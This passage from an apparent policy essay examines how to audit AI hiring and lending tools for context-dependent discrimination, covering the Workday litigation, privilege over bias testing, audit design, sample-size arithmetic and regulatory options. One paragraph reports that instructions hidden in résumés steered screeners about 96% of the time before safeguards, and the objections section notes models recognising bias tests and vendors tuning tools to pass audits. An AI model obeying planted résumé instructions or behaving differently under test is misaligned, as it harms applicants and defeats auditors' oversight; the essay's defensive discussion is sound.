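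Context-dependent discrimination makes group lawsuits harder to bring. Pooling evidence across employers gives applicants a common case but can hide gaps between groups in particular positions. Analyzing each position separately reveals those gaps but suggests that the applicants' cases differ. An individual suit over one job avoids this problem, but few rejected applicants could afford the experts it would require.

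The plaintiffs have also struggled to get data. The employers own their applicant records, and the court ruled in 2026 that Workday neither controls nor possesses them. Workday says the data the plaintiffs did obtain contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse the age gap at the centre of the collective action.

### Do these rules encourage companies to look?

In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret under attorney-client privilege. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge relied on three of Workday's statements: its lawyers had selected the data, the tests were for legal advice rather than business purposes, and no regulator had received the data. Workday did not lose the privilege by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet, so a vendor can advertise that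 it tests for bias without revealing the results.

Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of such testing. This may encourage companies to test when they otherwise would not. But a test that engineers use to improve a product looks more like ordinary business work than legal advice, so the most useful tests may be the least protected from disclosure. A company that wants credit for its testing under California's rules would probably also have to disclose it.

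A simplified example shows the incentives. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its prompts produces an unlawful gap. If there is a gap and the company does not test for it, the gap continues and damages could reach $5 million. If the company tests and fixes the gap at once, it owes past applicants at most $3 million.

| What the company does | Chance that applicants prove an existing gap | Damages | Expected cost |
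|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 5% | $5 million | $25,000 |
| Tests, and a court can order disclosure | 50% | $3 million | $150,000 |
| Tests, and the results are privileged | 5% | $3 million | $15,000 |

A company that cared only about cost would avoid a test it might have to disclose. It would pay for a privileged test only if the test cost less than $10,000. If applicants could prove the gap half the time without the company's help, ignoring the gap would cost the company $250,000 on average. Even a test that a court could order it to disclose would then be worth up to $100,000.

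Real companies also care about their reputation and hiring good people, and they may doubt that federal policy will last. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that they had seen fewer new clients for broad audits of employment practices in recent years, but a compliance lawyer had not noticed a major shift. She tells clients that courts will probably hear disputes over today's decisions after President Trump's term ends.

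Outside evidence may become scarcer. The judge protected Workday's bias tests but ordered the company to hand over the reports on its workforce's race and sex that large employers must file with the EEOC each year. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending those reports (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

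## How could audits be designed to find context-dependent discrimination?

An audit that looks for context-dependent discrimination needs real records and paired tests. None of the three legal regimes requires both, but researchers have tried most of the steps separately.

Imagine a logistics company that uses a language model to score résumés from 0 to 100. Its recruiters see only applicants who score at least 70.

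### Record the system

The auditor first saves everything that could change a score: the model's version and settings, the full prompt, the job advertisement, the software that extracts text from résumés, and the cut-off. Roy and colleagues argue that an audit should cover this whole configured system rather than the model alone.

In their experiments, a screener waived a requirement about 65% of the time when users without the authority to do so asked it to. Clear permission rules and a marked separation between instructions and résumé text cut this to 1%. Similar protections cut the success rate of instructions hidden in résumés from about 96% to below 6%. If recruiters or applicants can override a screener as easily as they could without these protections, a test of the official prompt won't show how the company really decides.

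The company should also log which prompt version produced each score. Otherwise nobody can later separate the old prompt's results from the new one's.

### Count real outcomes by position

The auditor then calculates selection rates at the real cut-off of 70, separately for each position and prompt version. The auditor also needs to report the number of applicants and a range of plausible values with each impact ratio.

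Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes calculating the minimum size in advance. Suppose the screener rejects half of all applicants. If four Black people apply for a position and the screener rejects all four, chance alone would produce that result one time in 16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With five rejections out of five, the probability falls to about 3%. If the screener rejects 80% of applicants, even 13 rejections out of 13 would be inconclusive. The auditor should list positions with groups this small as untestable, not as passed.

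Medical audits can also have too few patients in each group to detect unfairness. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing models that predict patients' risks, needed roughly 8,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 in its fairness measure. None of the 78 groups in its benchmark was that large, and the median group had 308 patients.

### Choose the contexts

Records cover only conditions that have already occurred, so the auditor also needs paired tests. Gao and colleagues drew 6,007 entry-level job postings, matched to the mix of large companies in the Kline, Rose and Walters experiment, and created four pairs of profiles for each posting. This design gives a good average across many jobs, but four pairs are too few to reveal a gap in any one job. An audit for context-dependent discrimination needs fewer contexts and many more pairs in each.

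The logistics company could pick ten of its advertisements at random and run each in five set-ups:

- the current prompt
- the current prompt without the company description
- the current prompt with an instruction to accept only the top 10%
- an advertisement that stresses cultural fit
- an advertisement that welcomes under-represented applicants

That makes 50 contexts. Karvonen and Marks found that company details and strict selection could bring out bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that the wording of an advertisement changed scores.

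A vendor could instead draw contexts at random from its customers' prompts to estimate how common discrimination is. But even if 50 randomly chosen prompts all passed a perfectly accurate test, nearly 6% of the vendor's prompts could still discriminate. The auditor should therefore also test contexts that look risky, and report those results separately so that they don't distort the estimate.

### Vary identity and qualifications

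The test applications should signal identity through names, colleges, memberships, hobbies and, where applicants write freely, dialect, and they should vary the strength of those signals. Chen and Xiao made 31 versions of each of 20 résumés and asked models to guess the applicant's ethnic background. Every model guessed correctly every time from the most explicit clues, but the models' success rates ranged from 9% to 69% with the faintest. A test with only obvious clues would have hidden those differences. But guessing someone's background is not discrimination, and any common effect on suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100.

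If the tool compares applicants directly, the auditor should run each comparison in both orders, as *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) did with résumés containing subtle cultural markers.

Audits also need to vary candidates' qualifications. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), demographic indicators had no significant average effect on a model's scores for freelancers, but the model weighed professional characteristics differently across groups. A paired test that gave everyone the same experience could miss a model in which extra experience raises men's scores more than women's.

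Most of the test résumés should be borderline. The auditor can find them by scoring each résumé several times without any identity signal and keeping those that score close to 70. Suppose one résumé in five is borderline, and a name changes decisions only in that fifth. A 5-point gap across all résumés is then a 25-point gap among the borderline ones. The auditor might need 310 pairs of randomly chosen résumés to detect the gap, but only about 60 pairs of borderline ones.

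The published results should include both gaps, since the larger one alone would exaggerate the effect on applicants as a whole. Testing a smaller set of strong and weak résumés would show whether the bias disappears when the right decision is obvious, as it did among the students Dovidio and Gaertner studied. The auditor should record scores as well as decisions, because Roy and colleagues found that scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did.

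### Check the test, then repeat it

The auditor should disguise some of the paired tests and run placebo versions to see how large a gap chance alone can produce.

To test whether an audit can find discrimination at all, the auditor can add a secret bias to a copy of the prompt and run the analysis on it. Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 secret biases in a model, and their method detected 34. If an audit misses a planted 5-point penalty, its failure to find a real one is weak evidence that none exists. Vohra and Ravikiran also recommend using several answer formats and checking that the applications assigned to each group are equally good.

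A result applies only to the system configuration the auditor recorded, so the company should rerun the paired tests after any change to the model, prompt, résumé software or cut-off, using new résumés each time.

### Sample sizes and cost

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula for comparing real applicants. With two groups of equal size, a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, it becomes

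$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of applicants in each group, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two selection rates. Distinguishing 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 applicants per group, and distinguishing 50% from 52% takes about 9,800. Comparing only qualified applicants takes more data, because unqualified applicants are left out of the comparison. In an example Singh and colleagues worked out for a model predicting income, this kind of comparison took about 1.6 times as many people.

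Paired tests need far fewer applications, because the two in each pair are equally good. The standard calculation is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{f}+0.84\sqrt{f-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $f$ is the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ, and $d$ is the gap. Suppose the decisions differ in 10% of pairs, with 7.5% favouring one group and 2.5% the other. The gap is 5 points, and the auditor needs about 310 pairs. If the model is less consistent and the decisions differ in 20% of pairs, the number doubles to about 630.

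The auditor also has to correct for running 50 tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so a result in any one context is significant only if its p-value is below 0.1%.

| Comparison | One context | 50 contexts | 50 contexts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants, 50% against 55% | 3,120 people | 156,000 | about 340,000 |
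| Real applicants, 50% against 52% | 19,600 people | 980,000 | about 2.1 million |
| Paired test, 5-point gap | 310 pairs | 15,500 | about 34,000 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict when several contexts have real gaps. If ten of the 50 contexts had them, fewer than 500 pairs per context might be enough, instead of 680.

These figures assume that every pair provides independent evidence. If the auditor uses each résumé in ten pairs, and results from the same résumé have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs 2.8 times as many pairs. Showing that discrimination depends on context is harder still, because an audit could find a significant gap in one context but not in another even if the true gap is the same in both. Before any correction, confirming a 5-point difference between two contexts' gaps takes about 620 pairs in each context.

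Few employers could find enough real applicants to detect small gaps between groups in individual positions, so finding those gaps requires paired tests. At pymetrics, the average position attracted only about 86 applicants who said they were Black. Records of real applicants can still reveal large gaps.

Computing costs are modest by comparison. Arcuschin and colleagues spent $5,043 on 3.9 million requests, or about 0.13 cents each, at January 2026 prices, with bulk discounts on some requests. At that rate, the 34,000 pairs in the table would cost about $90. Testing both race and sex through three kinds of signal would take 300 tests of about 850 pairs each and cost about $660 in total.

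A more expensive model with long prompts could cost ten times as much, but staff would probably cost more. Two reviewers who each spent ten minutes per résumé would need about 170 hours in total for 500 résumés. This review is hard to skip because an edit meant to change only a person's identity can change something else. An automatic quality check by Arcuschin and colleagues rejected 42% of the traits they had planned to test.

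### Finding cases nobody thought to test

A protocol can still miss a signal or context that its designer never considered. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 applications and propose traits that might affect decisions. Their software then created versions of each application with and without each trait. It tested the traits in stages and dropped unpromising ones early, which cut the cost by about a third.

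Across hiring, lending and university admissions, the search found 52 biases at about $97 each. Some involved race and gender, but others were less expected. For example, two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Users must judge for themselves whether such a preference is legitimate. The search excluded biases that models openly gave as reasons for their decisions. A legal audit should include them, because stating a discriminatory reason does not make it lawful.

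In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) automate more of the audit. Most of the team work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. One language model writes résumés without identity signals, then adds details such as sex, age, disability or a long commute. A second program ranks the résumés by how closely they match a job. The design includes both qualified and unqualified applicants, because a tool could discriminate by promoting weak applicants from a favoured group.

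Their demonstration, published in August 2026, used five jobs, 100 basic résumés per job, and ten versions of each résumé. Of the 90 checks, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. Between 1.6% and 3.2% of applicants moved into or out of the top ten when their identity details changed. One of the four checks that needed investigation concerned the neutral résumés, so it was about ranking quality rather than bias.

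These results are less reassuring than they look because Yashwant and colleagues ranked each version only against résumés with the same identity details. If the program had taken ten points off every older disabled woman's score, their order would have stayed the same, and so would the top ten. The check on average scores would have caught this penalty, but the checks on rankings and shortlists could not. The study's "impact ratio" measures how many people kept their places, not how often each group was selected. Auditors could fix this by placing one altered résumé at a time among unaltered ones.

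Most versions also changed several traits at once, so an auditor could not tell which trait caused any gap. The researchers ran the experiment once and did not release their code. But they set the pass marks in advance, which prevents an auditor from choosing lenient ones after seeing the results.

The widest search, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), went beyond hiring and lending to everyday activities drawn from a US government survey of how people spend their time. For each activity, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then role-played 20 invented people from each group and chose for each one.

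The researchers tested 804 combinations of an activity with race, gender identity or political ideology, and found 506 in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In one, 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, compared with 100% of the characters in the other political groups.

The 506 cases do not show how common bias is, because the system rewrote a scenario up to three times if no gap appeared. With four attempts at the 5% threshold, chance could produce up to about 150 cases. Most are probably real, though. In reruns of 306 cases on two other models, the groups came out in the same order 93% and 94% of the time.

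They then asked 500 US adults to compare pairs of cases and choose which deserved a bias review first. People who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Combined, their 8,010 choices still placed 36 cases clearly above average in priority and 34 clearly below. The size of the gap affected priority only for political ideology. Some participants dismissed gaps that matched their own stereotypes, including one who thought men were normally more "handsoff" with children.

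The atlas provides little direct evidence about hiring tools, because the model acted as a member of each group instead of judging one. But it suggests that outsiders such as job seekers, recruiters and people from affected groups could propose contexts for a hiring audit to test. An auditor should keep a concern even if a majority votes to drop it, and Alexander and colleagues likewise advise keeping dissenting views.

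### Rules, data and access

Changing what audits must report would be the simplest reform. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want New York City to require records from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. They also want the city to stop letting auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and they call for tests that change only a person's identity. Recent local records would be more relevant, but they would leave fewer applicants for each position. Including very small groups helps only if readers can see how uncertain the ratios are. Requiring results by position and at the real cut-off would do more to reveal context-dependent discrimination than using recent local records or including very small groups.

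Auditors need to know applicants' groups to calculate those results. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants their race, and most records didn't include it. A rule could require employers to invite every applicant to state their race and sex, with the answers stored separately from the application. Applicants could still decline, so auditors would need to report how much the missing answers could change each ratio.

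The EU requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. If that is too short to gather enough applicants for a position, a company could delete the applications but keep counts of how many passed, by group, position and prompt version, until it had enough data for a test.

Independent researchers need access on terms that don't let a vendor suppress bad results. Under the agreement between pymetrics and Bommasani and colleagues, company secrets were protected, but pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto the research. But pymetrics had to agree to these terms, and a company that expects bad results has little reason to. The researchers therefore want policymakers to create new routes for independent research. Even permission to submit test applications and see the results would help.

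A formally independent auditor can still rely on whatever data the client supplies. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell audits themselves, propose that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems. Investigators would run each system together with its developers and the auditor. Such a check would probably have exposed the New York audit that used randomly generated scores.

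Continuous monitoring would find problems sooner than a yearly audit, but checking the same data repeatedly produces false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues used a method that requires stronger evidence at first and less as data accumulate. For a single test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it allows less than 0.01 percentage points of that risk after a quarter of the data and about 0.6 points after half. A monitor using this method could stop a tool early if it found a very large gap, but would be unlikely to stop it because of one bad week.

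These measures depend on one another. Position-level ratios require group data, and a paired test of the real prompt requires access and logs. If regulators could add only one measure, access to the configured system would probably help most, because paired tests can find gaps that most employers have too few applicants to detect.

### Objections

Small employers could not afford to test 50 contexts, even if the computing were cheap. Vendors could do most of the testing once for all their customers, and an employer could then test only its own prompt and jobs. An employer that uses a vendor's prompt unchanged would have little left to test.

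Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing detailed results than to paired testing, because paired testing uses invented people. If only one Native American woman applied for a position, publishing a selection rate of 0% for her group would reveal that she was rejected. Employers could publish results only for groups above a minimum size and give the rest to the auditor in confidence. The sensitive data could still leak, so these records need strict access controls and a deletion date.

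An auditor can run a paired test without access to the model's code or internal workings, which could address vendors' possible objections that an audit would expose trade secrets. Editing the model's internal representations of race would require that access. The auditor does need the prompt, which may be valuable, but a confidentiality agreement can cover it. The public summary could describe the conditions tested without printing the prompt.

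Vendors might also tune their tools to pass an audit. A developer that knew the test names and résumés could train a model to treat them equally without changing how it responds to other signals. The risk is serious because models nearly always recognise an obvious bias test. Regulators could publish the method but keep the test items secret, replace them each year and include disguised tests. Auditors could also compare the test results with real outcomes, although a gap in real outcomes may have causes other than discrimination. No audit can fully prevent tuning, and secret items make it harder for others to check the auditor's work.

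### What regulators could change now

New laws may be slow to arrive, but existing agencies could still improve audits. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) observes that US lawmakers have introduced many AI bills but enacted few laws, and that those laws have limited reach.

New York City's hiring law leaves the formulas to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department could amend its rule to require results by position, at the employer's real cut-off and with a significance test. It could probably also define when a new model or prompt requires a new audit. Its authority to require paired tests is less clear, because the statute specifically mentions disparate impact. The department could also use its existing powers to re-examine a sample of audits, which would fit the more aggressive enforcement that WilmerHale expects. The City Council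 would probably have to act to place duties on vendors or set a minimum impact ratio.

In the EU, the Commission could recommend breaking down results by job, prompt version and group in its coming guidance on monitoring. The committee writing the bias standard could add paired tests and tests of borderline applicants before the standard is finished. Neither document would be strictly binding, but the Act requires employers to monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so a provider could make such checks routine by including position-level checks in those instructions. The Commission could also use its power to extend outside assessment to hiring and credit systems.

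US lending regulators could run paired tests on a copy of a lender's model without restoring the effects test, because paired tests look for disparate treatment. Using a copy would avoid submitting false applications for real loans. Examiners already know how to look for marginal applicants, and they could test several products and prompts in the same examination.

Federal agencies seem unlikely to do this soon because they have been reducing fair lending examinations. Regulators in states such as New York have more reason to try, and they could also use their disparate impact laws to ask for approval rates by product and branch. A future CFPB could restore the effects test through a new rule, although the courts may settle that question first.
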